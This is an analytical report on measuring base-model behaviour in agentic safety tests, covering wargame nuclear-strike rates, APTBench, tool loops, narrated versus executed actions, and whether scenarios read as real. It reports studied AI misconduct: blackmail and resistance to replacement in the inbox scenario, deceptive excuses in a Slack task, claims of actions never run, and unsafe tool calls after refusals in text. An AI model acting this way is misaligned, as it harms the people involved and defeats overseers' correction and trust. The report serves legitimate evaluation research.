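| Text in the reasoning field | Actions that followed |
|---|---|
| The prompt's own description of the field ("a string of your private thoughts…") | Green waits |
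| "blahblah blahblah blah" | Blue increases its military capacities and suggests to Purple that they work together |
| The opening text of *Star Wars* | Orange makes a security agreement with Blue and starts peace negotiations |
| "N/A" | Blue attacks White, disarms, and asks Green to join forces against White |
| A report to "Morpheus" that recommends raising tensions with Purple | Red sends the world a message of peace and enters arbitration with Purple |

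Most of these reasoning texts would be normal in another kind of document. A page that shows a JSON template often shows it twice, programmers type "blah" into a field they are testing, and a briefing about hostile powers reads somewhat like the start of a space opera. These explanations are guesses, because Rivera and colleagues print the examples without interpreting them. They also don't count how often such answers occurred.

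The actions in the right-hand column still use names from the list, so counting parse failures would probably not have revealed a problem with these turns. Anyone who runs a base model through a scenario therefore needs to read the transcripts or have a judge check whether each turn's reasoning is about the task at all.

GPT-4-Base also had a smaller context window than the other models, so the researchers removed the list of past actions from its prompt and left only the daily summaries. They tested this cut on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 and found no significant change in how far those models escalated. They did not test it on GPT-4-Base, which may have needed the list more. Each line of the list gave an actor, a target and the exact name of an action, so the list would have served as a set of few-shot examples. The published system prompt describes the JSON fields but contains no completed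 answer.

Small cues of this kind can strongly affect a base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes tests that started a model's answer with a few tokens that had worked well on mathematics. On 164 programming problems, these openings raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for Olmo-3-7B and 5 for Olmo-3-32B. The gains depended on the prompt and the model, and Llama-3.1-8B remained poor at mathematics with every opening tested. In the wargame, the harness could have written the opening of the JSON object and the first words of the reasoning, such as "As the leader of Purple, I". This might have prevented some of the nonsense, which would mean that the rendering partly caused it.

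### Nuclear strikes and random choice

In the neutral scenario, 7.08% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, compared with 0.21% for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4. Rivera and colleagues conclude that the gap shows how much safety training matters. But two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so choosing actions at random would give a similar rate, about 7.4%.

| Kind of action | Number on the list | Random choice | GPT-4-Base, neutral scenario |
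|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2 | 7.4% | 7.08% |
| Violent but not nuclear | 4 | 14.8% | 5.65% |
| Non-violent escalation | 6 | 22.2% | 11.60% |
| All others | 15 | 55.6% | 75.67% |

The nuclear rate has a margin of 1.65 points either way, so it is indistinguishable from the rate that random choice would produce. On its own, it is not evidence that GPT-4-Base was inclined towards nuclear war.

The other rows show that the model was not choosing at random, however. It used conventional violence less than half as often as chance would predict. A random player would also choose twice as many violent actions as nuclear ones, while GPT-4-Base chose more nuclear ones. To see how much this matters, suppose that a share λ of its choices were random and the rest came from a cautious player who never used force. Then

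violent share = λ × 14.8%

nuclear share = λ × 7.4%

The violent share of 5.65% gives λ = 0.38, which implies a nuclear share of 2.8%. The actual share was two and a half times as high. A mix of random and cautious choices can't explain that, so something made the nuclear actions more likely than other kinds of force.

The prompt and the kind of story it set up could explain the nuclear strikes without any disposition in the model. The two nuclear actions came last in the list, and the prompt mentioned nuclear strikes once more in a note about which nations could launch them. Stories about rival nuclear powers also tend to raise the question of whether anyone will use the weapons. Once one nation had launched a strike, the next day's summary could report it to all eight, which would make further strikes more likely.

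The baseline itself is uncertain because nuclear actions were not always available. A nation had to possess nuclear weapons before it could launch a strike, and some first had to acquire them. If nations could strike on a fraction f of their choices, and the count leaves out impossible attempts, a random player's nuclear share would be roughly

f × 7.4%

If f is one half, the rate expected by chance is 3.7%, and GPT-4-Base's rate would be nearly twice that. The published percentages are shares of the actions the models submitted, and it isn't clear whether they include attempted strikes by nations without weapons.

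Messages also complicate the baseline, since the rules allowed any number of them. Across the three scenarios, GPT-4-Base averaged 7.38 messages and 2.48 nuclear strikes per nation. Messages made up about a fifth of its actions. If they are excluded, nuclear strikes make up about 9% of the rest, compared with 7.7% for random choice among the remaining 26 actions.

A better sign of coherence is whether the model reacted to what had just happened. The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for a conciliatory one to 60 for a nuclear one, and added up each nation's scores for the day. These are the averages for the first day:

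| Model | Neutral | After the invasion | After the cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.85 | 9.18 | 8.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.15 | 15.62 | 11.10 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.17 | 6.22 | 2.42 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.23 | 7.65 | 3.83 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.80 | 10.25 | 6.17 |

All four post-trained models had higher scores when the game opened with an invasion, but GPT-4-Base did not. Its averages have margins of plus or minus three to four points, which could hide a modest reaction, but there is no sign that its first moves depended on whether a war had just begun. The missing action history can't explain this, because no model had past actions to read on the first day.

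GPT-4-Base's score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.80 on the first day to 26.52 on the eighth, and was 26.50 on the last. A player who picked a steady number of actions at random from the full list would show no such rise. The model may have been responding to the growing hostility in the summaries. Alternatively, more nations may have acquired nuclear weapons, so that more of its random picks could take effect.

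The model's stated reasons don't settle the question. It accompanied one nuclear attack with "I just want to have peace in the world," and Rivera and colleagues caution that a stated reason is probably not an accurate guide to why the model chose an action.

A few changes to the experiment would help separate disposition from noise. Shuffling the list of actions for every prompt would reveal any preference for names near the end. Replacing the nuclear actions with harmless ones in the same positions would show whether the model picks those equally often. Checking the targets would also help, since a model that follows the story should attack its nation's enemies more often than its allies. A blackmail scenario needs a similar baseline. If a base model can choose among five prepared emails and one is a threat, a blackmail rate of 20% could be due to chance.

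### Fixed transcripts in APTBench

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) think end-to-end agent tests are not feasible for base models, which struggle with complex instructions and tasks of many turns. To measure a base model's potential as an agent before its developers spend money on post-training, they instead take records of tasks that a person or an agent completed successfully, cut each one off partway through, and ask the model only for the next step.

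The model either chooses from several options or writes a short text. Most questions come after three worked examples, so that the model can pick up the answer format without following an instruction. A multiple-choice question about Ines's email might look like this:

```
Ines asks to move today's meeting from 14:00 to 15:00.
Action 1: Calendar[today, 15:00]
Observation 1: free
Which step should the assistant take next?
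A. Look up 15:00 again.
B. Accept the new time.
C. Finish without replying.
Answer:
```

The benchmark has 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about online research. Some test planning, while others test single actions, such as writing the next command, or more specific skills, such as finding a bug. To create wrong options, the researchers had a language model damage a correct plan by leaving out steps, changing their order or adding harmful ones. For software repairs, they used the agent's thoughts from later in the same record as wrong options. A thought such as "I need to fix this method" is sensible but wrong if the agent has already fixed it and should now run a test. To choose correctly, the model has to keep track of what has already happened.

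Results vary a lot between models and tasks. The average software score was 24.27 for Qwen3-1.7B and 38.75 for Qwen3-4B, but only 41.62 for the 8-billion-parameter version. When models had to pick the faulty piece of code from four options, accuracy ranged from 22% to 34%, so none did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. On a task that required the exact next command in a repair, the best model, Kimi K2, got 30.29% right. Qin and colleagues count a command as correct only if it matches the original exactly, although another command might have worked as well.

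On that same task, GLM-4.5 scored 0.00%, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%. Yet GLM-4.5 had the highest score on a similar task about installing software. This looks more like a problem with the answer's format or the very long input than a total inability to write commands. So even a fixed question with worked examples can fail to separate formatting problems from lack of ability.

Qin and colleagues tested whether base models' APTBench scores predict how well their post-trained versions do on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They report a strong positive correlation. General tests predicted much less. For example, six models whose base versions all scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. The comparison includes only models with public base versions, and it uses the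 software test to judge APTBench's research questions too.

The correlation became stronger when the researchers removed the tasks with the longest inputs, which they attribute to some models' weakness with long texts. Those tasks come closest to testing whether a model can keep a long transcript coherent, so the result weakens the case for using the overall score to judge that ability.

APTBench also can't show how a base model behaves when it runs freely. Every question begins with a correct record that someone else produced. If the model answers one question badly, the next starts from a correct record again, so its mistakes never accumulate. With multiple-choice questions, the model can't change the subject, invent an observation or do something nobody thought of. But in a free run, even rare lapses add up. A wargame with eight nations and 14 days requires 112 answers. If each had a 99%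 chance of making sense, and the lapses were independent, the chance of a game without a single nonsensical answer would be

0.99¹¹² ≈ 0.32

In practice the lapses would probably not be independent, since a model that has read its own nonsense is likely to write more.

The fixed-record method could still be useful for a misalignment scenario. A researcher can write the inbox and Alex's earlier replies by hand, let the base model write only the decisive email, and repeat this many times. This keeps the transcript coherent up to the decision, but the base model's choice follows a history it might never have produced.

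### Invented observations

A free run also has a problem that fixed questions avoid. Without a stop string, the model writes the environment's reply itself, since that is the most likely text after a complete command. The transcript can stay coherent because the invented reply comes from the model's own predictions and tends to fit the preceding text, perhaps better than the real result would. For example, the model may write that Martin is free at 15:00 because that continues the story most easily, while the real calendar shows a dentist's appointment. Similarly, if the model writes Alex's threat to Kyle and then Kyle's surrender, everything Alex does afterwards is a response to an email that the model invented. A coherent transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agent was interacting with its environment.

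Developers who connect base models to tools take precautions against this. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models to solve mathematics problems with a program interpreter. Its harness stops the model as soon as it completes a block of code, "to prevent the model from hallucinating tool outputs", and then adds the real result. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine. The model puts each query between two tags, and when it writes the closing tag, the harness stops it and inserts the search results.

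Counts of how often a base model invents observations without such a precaution are hard to find. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) provides related evidence. It reports that the base model Qwen2.5-7B writes code as part of its reasoning in some answers to logic puzzles, and that training with rewards for correct answers makes this less common. If no interpreter runs the code, any output the model writes after it is a guess. But a count of answers with code doesn't show how many include a made-up output, or how many of those outputs are correct.

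A researcher could easily measure how often a base model invents observations. They would save a few hundred transcripts, each ending just after the agent finishes a command, let the model continue without a stop string, and count the continuations that contain an observation. Where the real result is known, they could also check how often the invented observation agrees with it.

### What real tool results do to the model

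With a stop string, every observation in the transcript is real, but real observations can also cause trouble. Xue and colleagues report scores for two untrained base models, with and without the interpreter. These scores are the closest thing here to a direct test of whether a tool loop helps or harms a base model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the hardest competitions at the bottom.

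| Test | 7B, text only | 7B, with tool | 32B, text only | 32B, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| AMC23 | 21.7 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| Olympiad | 15.4 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| AIME24 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| AIME25 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The smaller model lost about two thirds of its score on MATH500 when it had the tool. The larger one lost much less there and improved on the three hardest tests. So a base model can take part in a tool loop, and Qin and colleagues' view looks too strong for short tasks like these. But the loop may make the model's answers worse, and the scores don't show whether the harm came from the tool's results, the instructions about code or programs that the model never finished.

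Xue and colleagues think part of the problem is that tool output, such as text from an interpreter, can be unlike anything the model would have predicted. When the model continues from that text, its own next tokens become more erratic. The harness feeds those tokens back as well, so the drift grows from turn to turn. In one transcript they examined, the model's tokens had high probabilities on the first turn, stretches of low-probability text appeared on the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it shows the kind of breakdown that asking for only one next step can't reveal.

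They also chose their rendering with base models in mind. The harness uses no chat template, since its special tokens would be unfamiliar to these models, and puts the plain words "Code Execution Result:" before each result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports leaving out the template. It reports that the official chat template sharply reduced the accuracy of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems.

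Xue and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for success, making successful attempts more likely. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score with the tool to 88.4%. The result is a post-trained model in this report's terms, but the training methods show which parts of a transcript cause problems.

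One such method is to mask the tool's text. Each token in the transcript gets a mask value m, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the harness inserted it. The training loss is then an average over the model's own tokens, where ℓₜ is the loss on token t:

loss = Σ mₜ ℓₜ / Σ mₜ

Without the mask, training would treat a search engine's text as the model's own choice. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that this encourages the model to generate external content itself instead of learning when and how to search. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, presents masking as a basic rule and recommends building the mask segment by segment as the transcript grows.

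Jin and colleagues measured the effect on the Qwen2.5-7B base model. After training with the mask, the model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 34.3% without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller difference for LLaMA-3.2-3B (36.07% compared with 34.53%) and less stable training without the mask.

Masking excludes observations from the loss but doesn't train the model to leave them to the environment, so the model probably keeps whatever ability to write search results it got from pre-training. Even after this training, the harness still stops the model at the end of a query. Masking also doesn't prevent the drift that Xue and colleagues describe, because the tool's text is still in the model's context when it writes its next turn.

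Their solution was to leave a whole transcript out of a training step if it contained what they call a void turn, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical examples are half a program, repeated text or an answer that ends too early. Leaving these transcripts out made training much more stable, whereas filtering out transcripts with very improbable tokens did not.

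Void turns would also be worth counting in a misalignment scenario, where they are turns with no email and no decision to stop. But deleting the runs that contain them, as Xue and colleagues do in training, could bias the result. If a base model becomes erratic mainly after it reads about the affair, the remaining runs would be those in which the affair affected it least, and their blackmail rate could differ from the rate across all runs. The researcher should report the rate both with and without the runs that contain void turns.

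If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, Jin and colleagues' harness instead adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the transcript and lets the model continue. This is reasonable for a search task, but it inserts a first-person thought that the model did not write. In Alex's inbox, a sentence like that could push the model to try something more drastic. A neutral notice from the mail program that no message was sent would keep the run going without adding to Alex's reasoning.

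Results from mathematics may also overstate the risk of drift in an office scenario. Emails from colleagues are in ordinary English, which should be more familiar to a base model than an interpreter's bare numbers and error messages. If unfamiliar text is the main cause of drift, a base model should stay coherent for longer in an email archive than in a coding session.

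## Does the model act, or only describe an agent acting?

A base model can continue Martin's inbox coherently without sending anything, for example by writing that the assistant told Ines 15:00 was fine. For measurement, a model acts when the harness finds a valid call in its output and runs it. It narrates when its text announces or reports an action that the harness never ran. Neither definition involves experience. A "sense of being able to act" is then measured by how often the model acts, how often it only narrates, and how probable each was.

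Asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = 0.04) between what language models said about their own behaviour and what they did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.28.

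### Counting actions and descriptions

The simplest measure of whether a model acts is the share of turns in which the harness runs a valid call. Base models can do badly on measures like this. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), 40.8% of the Qwen3-4B base model's attempts at mathematics problems had no valid final answer at the start of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.7% later on. A missing answer is not a missing tool call, but in both cases the output lacks the fixed form that the software requires. When Jin and colleagues trained models to search, the instruction-tuned models also started ahead of the base models, which eventually caught up. The 7-billion-parameter base model began to search often only after it had dropped its filler words.

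A missing call doesn't always mean that the model narrated. It may have changed the subject or left out a bracket. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has a scoring scheme that helps here. A judge looks for a stated intention to call a tool, then checks it against the call. Applied to Ines's email, it would work like this:

| Thought | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I will accept. | Reply[Ines: 15:00 is fine.] | Consistent |
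| I will accept. | Finish[] | Omission |
| I will check the calendar. | Reply[Ines: 15:00 is fine.] | Wrong tool |
| I will accept 15:00. | Reply[Ines: 16:00 is fine.] | Wrong parameter |
| Ines wants to meet an hour later. | Reply[Payroll: Please resend my payslip.] | Action out of nowhere |

The scheme only covers stated intentions, so a researcher should add a category for narrated actions, where the text reports an action as already done, such as "I have replied to Ines", but the model made no tool call.

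The judge also needs the harness's log. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 post-trained models in a ReAct loop with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of transcripts, depending on the model, the model reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The harness partly caused this. It set no stop string, and if the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output, it accepted the answer and ignored the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 transcripts in which a proprietary model made no call. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of transcripts in this harness and in 93.5% with its native function calling, so a low action rate can't be attributed solely to the model.

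Human annotators missed many of these cases. Gurram's log-checking program disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 18 transcripts, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators had only a description of each task, not the correct answer, which made these cases easier to miss.

A model that rarely acts can also look safe. Gurram corrupted one argument in each agent's first call to see whether the agent would recover. In an earlier analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to reject 95% of these corruptions, but it had made hardly any calls to corrupt. In a blackmail test, if the model writes that Alex threatened Kyle but the harness sent no email, the researcher should record a narrated threat rather than blackmail or a refusal.

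### The probability of a call

Measuring how often a model takes a rare action requires many samples. Instead, one can stop at the point where the model must either start a tool call or continue in prose, and read the probabilities of each. Schick and colleagues did this with GPT-J, using the probability of the opening bracket that starts a call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, did it with Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model that begins every call with a special token.

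Their prompts contained role instructions, a tool list and a template showing how to write a call. The request was either neutral or asked for analysis, for example to "discuss" a function instead of writing it. They then removed parts of the prompt and measured the average probability of a call over 200 tasks:

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool list and template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
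| Role and tool list | 0.0000006 | 0.0000000008 |
| Role and template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

Nearly all of the model's tendency to call a tool came from the template, while the tool list made the model more selective. Part of the drop in tool calls without the template may be an artefact, because the measure would miss calls written in another notation.

Gong and colleagues also found a direction in the model's activations that works like a switch. Adding it at one layer made the model start a tool call on every held-out analysis request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the matching requests to write code. The same direction, rescaled, controlled calls to an email tool in all 100 test pairs. Its effect was weaker in long customer-service transcripts, where subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. They found similar switches in six other post-trained models.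 Looking for a switch in a base model would show whether it exists before post-training.

A base model usually has no single token that starts a call, so the measure has to compare sets of openings. If A contains openings of a valid call and N contains openings of narration, then

action share = P(A) / (P(A) + P(N))

Suppose that after Alex's thought about a message, "Action 1: Reply[" has a probability of 0.06, "The assistant replied" has 0.02 and "I told her" has 0.01. The action share is 0.06 / 0.09, or about 67%. This share leaves out the other 91% of the probability, which includes narration that starts in ways nobody listed. The researcher should therefore also report P(A) + P(N) and check the result by sampling whole continuations. If the harness writes "Action 1:" itself, the share will be close to 100% whatever the model would have done otherwise.

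Small changes in wording can have a much larger effect than differences between models. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the call rate of Qwen2.5 72B on graph problems varied by 99 percentage points across several wordings of the prompt. The variation disappeared when every wording ended in the same sentence instead of its own clause about the output format. The same change reduced the range for Llama 8B from 69 points to 9, but increased it for Qwen3 8B from 10 to 21.

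### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Even when a model can make tool calls, its actions may not match its written answers. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found post-trained models that refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its calls. In the worst case, a model made unsafe calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

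The difference extends beyond refusals. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models either judged a proposed action in text or handled the same situation with tools. Across 48 scenarios, every model asked the user for guidance less often when it had to act. The two versions also differed in response format and in whether the model saw the proposed action, so acting may not be the only cause.

A base model has had no refusal training, so we can't use these results to predict how large its gap would be. But they do make it risky to substitute a narrated decision for an action. We can't infer from a story in which Alex decides against blackmail what the model would have written in an email to Kyle.

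### Safety training with unused tools

Anthropic found this problem in its own models. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's subsequent blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap in tool settings, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI behaves. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

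To test whether more varied training helps, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4's base model some supervised fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning on several mixtures of tasks. In the plain tasks, a user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. The augmented tasks kept the user's message but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which were written to make the request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present.

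The researchers then tested the models on three honeypots, scenarios that tempt an agent to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models whose training included augmented tasks improved faster. The post's introduction says this training "substantially reduced" misalignment, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant" and shows the scores only as curves. The more modest description seems safer. The tool definitions and system prompts changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

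Other results in the post suggest that safety training doesn't need tools to affect behaviour with them:

| Training data | Misalignment before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 honeypot transcripts in which the assistant behaves well | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts with better ethical reasoning | 22% | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of chats advising users on their own dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
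| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories of good AIs | 65% | 19% |

The last row gives blackmail rates, and the others are averages over the three honeypots. The advice chats don't show an agent at work, yet they helped as much as a far larger set of simulated honeypots. So the gap seems to have depended as much on whether training explained good conduct as on whether tools were present. The documents were added before chat training and look like pre-training text, so their effect supports the idea that expectations from pre-training matter.

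All of these rates come from models with at least some chat training. If the explanation is right, a base model should also misbehave in these scenarios when it manages to act, because it has only the expectations from pre-training, but that prediction is untested here. The experiment also gives no reason to think that merely putting a list of unused tools in the prompt would improve a base model's behaviour, because the improvement came from training.

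### The agent's name

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the agent's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the agent had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. They think a different name detaches the model from the Claude character that safety training shaped, which fits the persona selection model. The agent in the published blackmail inbox is named Alex, so some of Claude's blackmail there may also be due to the name.

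A base model has no safety-trained Claude character, but it may have read about Claude. An experimenter could run both models with both names and calculate

name effect = rate with another name − rate with "Claude"

Suppose the effect is 20 points in the post-trained model and 5 in the base model. About 15 points would then be due to post-training. The comparison only works if both models produce enough valid actions.

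### Tool syntax as a clue to the speaker

A name is an explicit clue to who is writing, and the notation of a tool call may be an implicit one. Marks and colleagues point out that no character learned in pre-training knows Anthropic's syntax for tool calls. One could argue from this that the markup itself tells the model what kind of speaker it is continuing. If people almost never write such calls and AI agents often do, then a call in the speaker's turn is strong evidence for an AI agent:

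odds after markup = odds before × P(markup | AI agent) / P(markup | human)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that an AI agent is writing the text are 1 to 20 before the markup appears. If the markup is 100 times as likely to come from an agent as from another writer, the odds rise to 5 to 1. The model would then draw on whatever it has learned about AI agents, including how they behave when someone threatens to shut them down.

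Marks and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which the model learns in post-training that the Assistant knows this syntax, much as it might learn that a character speaks Greek, and the Assistant remains a character with many human traits. They mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer. Evidently, a post-trained model can be skilled with tools and still describe itself as human. The MacBook claim is also a narrated action.

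The argument from markup depends on the base model's age. An older model might treat the markup as a programmer's documentation, while one trained on agent transcripts would be more likely to infer an agent. To compare the two accounts, a researcher could give Alex the same story and the same ability to send email, once through mail headers and once through tool calls, and look only at runs with a valid email. If the markup adds only a skill, Alex should behave much the same in both. A difference would be harder to interpret, because markup also changes what kind of document the model is continuing.

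### How the renderings compare

The features of a rendering probably affect acting and narrating in different ways. The expectations in this table are untested on base models.

| Feature | Expected effect on a base model |
|---|---|
| List of tools | Fewer calls to tools that don't exist, but not many more calls overall |
| Worked example of a successful call | Many more valid calls |
| First person instead of third | More calls and less narration |
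| Open reply field | An email almost every time, with any narration inside it |

A tool list can affect refusal as well as tell the model which tools it has. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that a formatted tool schema weakened the internal signals of refusal compared with the same information as flat text. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is present, before anyone tells the model to use it. Both results concern models trained to refuse, so a base model may not show the same effect.

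A worked example shows the model how to format a call and that calls have results. A researcher could separate the two effects by changing only the result in the example, from "Reply sent." to "Delivery failed." If the model then attempts fewer replies, its behaviour depends on whether actions in the document seem to work. This is probably the closest an experiment can get to testing whether the model has a sense of being able to act.

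*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that only 62 of 42,500 continuations by Pythia-410M contained a first-person statement by an AI. An OLMo base model, trained on text containing more about AI, produced 765 such continuations, but 74% of them came when the prompt asked for a story about a chatbot. Third-person phrases such as "the chatbot replied" appeared in 29% of all the OLMo model's continuations. Post-training reversed the balance between first and third person by a factor of thirty. The prompts included questions such as "Are you conscious?" and were not office tasks, but the results suggest that a base model will by default write about an AI more readily than as one, so the harness should start the agent's turn in the first person.

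Changing a prompt's grammatical person can also change the model's decision. *ABHBench* (2026) puts models in the role of an android that may shoot someone, and rewriting its prompts in the third person significantly changed some models' shooting rates. The rewrite also changed the question from what the android does to what an observer would prefer, so the pronoun may not be the only cause. Either way, researchers shouldn't pool first-person and third-person runs of the blackmail scenario.

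When the prompt ends in an open reply field, such as an email that already has its header, a valid-action rate near 100% results from the layout and is little evidence of the model's tendency to act. It is more useful to count the emails that claim an action that never happened, such as moving a meeting in a calendar the agent can't reach. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks post-trained agents' claims against their own tool records, and the same check would work on a base model's emails.

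## Does the rendered scenario read as real, as fiction or as a test?

Even if the harness sends a valid threat from Alex, the researcher doesn't know what kind of document the model was continuing. The inbox may have resembled an office archive, a thriller about an AI or a transcript from a safety paper, and a threat is far more likely in some of these than in others.

Discussions of a scenario's "realism" tend to conflate whether the text resembles real records, whether the model treats it as fiction, and whether the model treats it as an evaluation. The answers can differ, since a novel can contain convincing emails and a real inbox from the week of a scandal can read like fiction. People can judge only the resemblance. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants rated the realism of test scenarios at an average of 4.10 out of 5. This suggests that the scenarios are written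 realistically, but a model may react to details that no human reader notices.

### What a base model can "believe"

A post-trained model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test. A base model can write such a sentence too, but only as part of the document. For a base model, "believing" that an inbox is real means predicting what usually follows in real inboxes. If k stands for a kind of document, then

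P(threat | inbox) = Σₖ P(k | inbox) × P(threat | inbox, k)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of document | Probability given the inbox | Chance of a threat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office archive | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Story about an AI | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1000 |
| Write-up of a safety test | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |

The total blackmail rate is about 11.6%. This model gives the inbox a better than even chance of being real, yet 86% of its threats come from the story. If a better rendering cut the story's probability to 0.05 and raised the archive's to 0.90, the rate would fall to about 3.6%, even though the model's predictions for each kind of document had not changed. Once a threat is in the transcript, the probability of a story rises from 25% to 86%, so later emails will probably continue the thriller. A real network may not sort documents so neatly, but the example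 shows why a blackmail rate depends on genre.

A scenario that reads as a test can also make a base model more likely to produce bad behavior, because the model may continue it as a document such as a paper's appendix, and papers tend to include the transcripts in which something went wrong. A post-trained model may instead respond as if it were being graded and behave better.

### Marks of an artificial inbox

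*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a guide for scoring how realistic a scenario is. It takes points off for convenient coincidences, companies with names like "Tech Company", a chief executive called John Smith, phone numbers full of fives, and tool results in a format that no real system would produce. These are reasonable suspicions, but the guide doesn't measure whether any of them changes a model's behaviour. For a rendered inbox, the evidence is thin:

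| Mark | Why it looks artificial | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every message matters to the plot | Most office mail is routine | Suspected cause of dramatic behaviour, but no known separate test |
| All senders write alike | A single author probably wrote everything | No known test |
| Impossible timestamps | A reply arrives before the question | No known test |
| Placeholder names | Authors use them when the name doesn't matter | No known test of generic names, only of the agent's own name |
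| Tool markup in a mail archive | Mail programs don't print it | No known test in email, though benchmark formatting affects whether models detect a test |

Uniform prose may be the worst giveaway to a base model that a scenario is invented, because predicting how a particular person writes is a large part of its training. If the payroll clerk, the chief executive and Kyle all write in the same careful paragraphs, the most likely explanation is that a novelist or a language model wrote all their emails. To vary the styles, several people could write the emails, or a researcher could adapt real ones. The researcher could test whether this matters by keeping the plot fixed and changing only the writing styles.

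A model can suspect a test even when the scenario is about ordinary work. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) asked post-trained agents to divide up a team's tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague named Bob, but one of them had to, and another agent kept asking for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. The agents also often wrote that they might be in an evaluation. The setting was mundane, but the researchers had removed the easy ways out, as the blackmail scenario also does.

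### The dispute over the blackmail scenario

After Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, a critic and one of the researchers behind it argued in an online forum about what it had shown. The critic thought a useful test should correspond to a real situation in which a model would receive similar text, respond similarly and thereby cause harm. The critic objected less to the lack of realism itself than to a story so contrived that it was hard to say what its real counterpart would be, or whether the "bad" action would be wrong there.

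The critic also rewrote the scenario. In the new versions, a company was switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3, the schedule was less rushed, and the staff behaved more professionally. The critic gave the executive's mistress a new surname because Claude had often guessed that she was related to the chief executive. The critic ran three versions, one of them without the affair, ten times each. Claude blackmailed someone in only one of the 30 runs, but it resisted the change in about half, by leaking the affair to colleagues or inventing technical dangers. Its reasoning often described the switch as a kind of death. The critic found this more alarming than the original result because it was harder to blame on a dramatic plot.

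Then the critic removed a passage from the system prompt that told the agent to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one version, the agent no longer talked about self-preservation. If half of the runs would otherwise have included such talk, the chance of none in ten would be about 0.1%, so the passage very probably mattered there. Another participant thought the passage read like AI safety writing about agents that protect their goals, which would make it a cue to genre as well as an instruction. But Claude still resorted to blackmail when the critic removed the same passage from the original scenario, so the passage was not the only cause.

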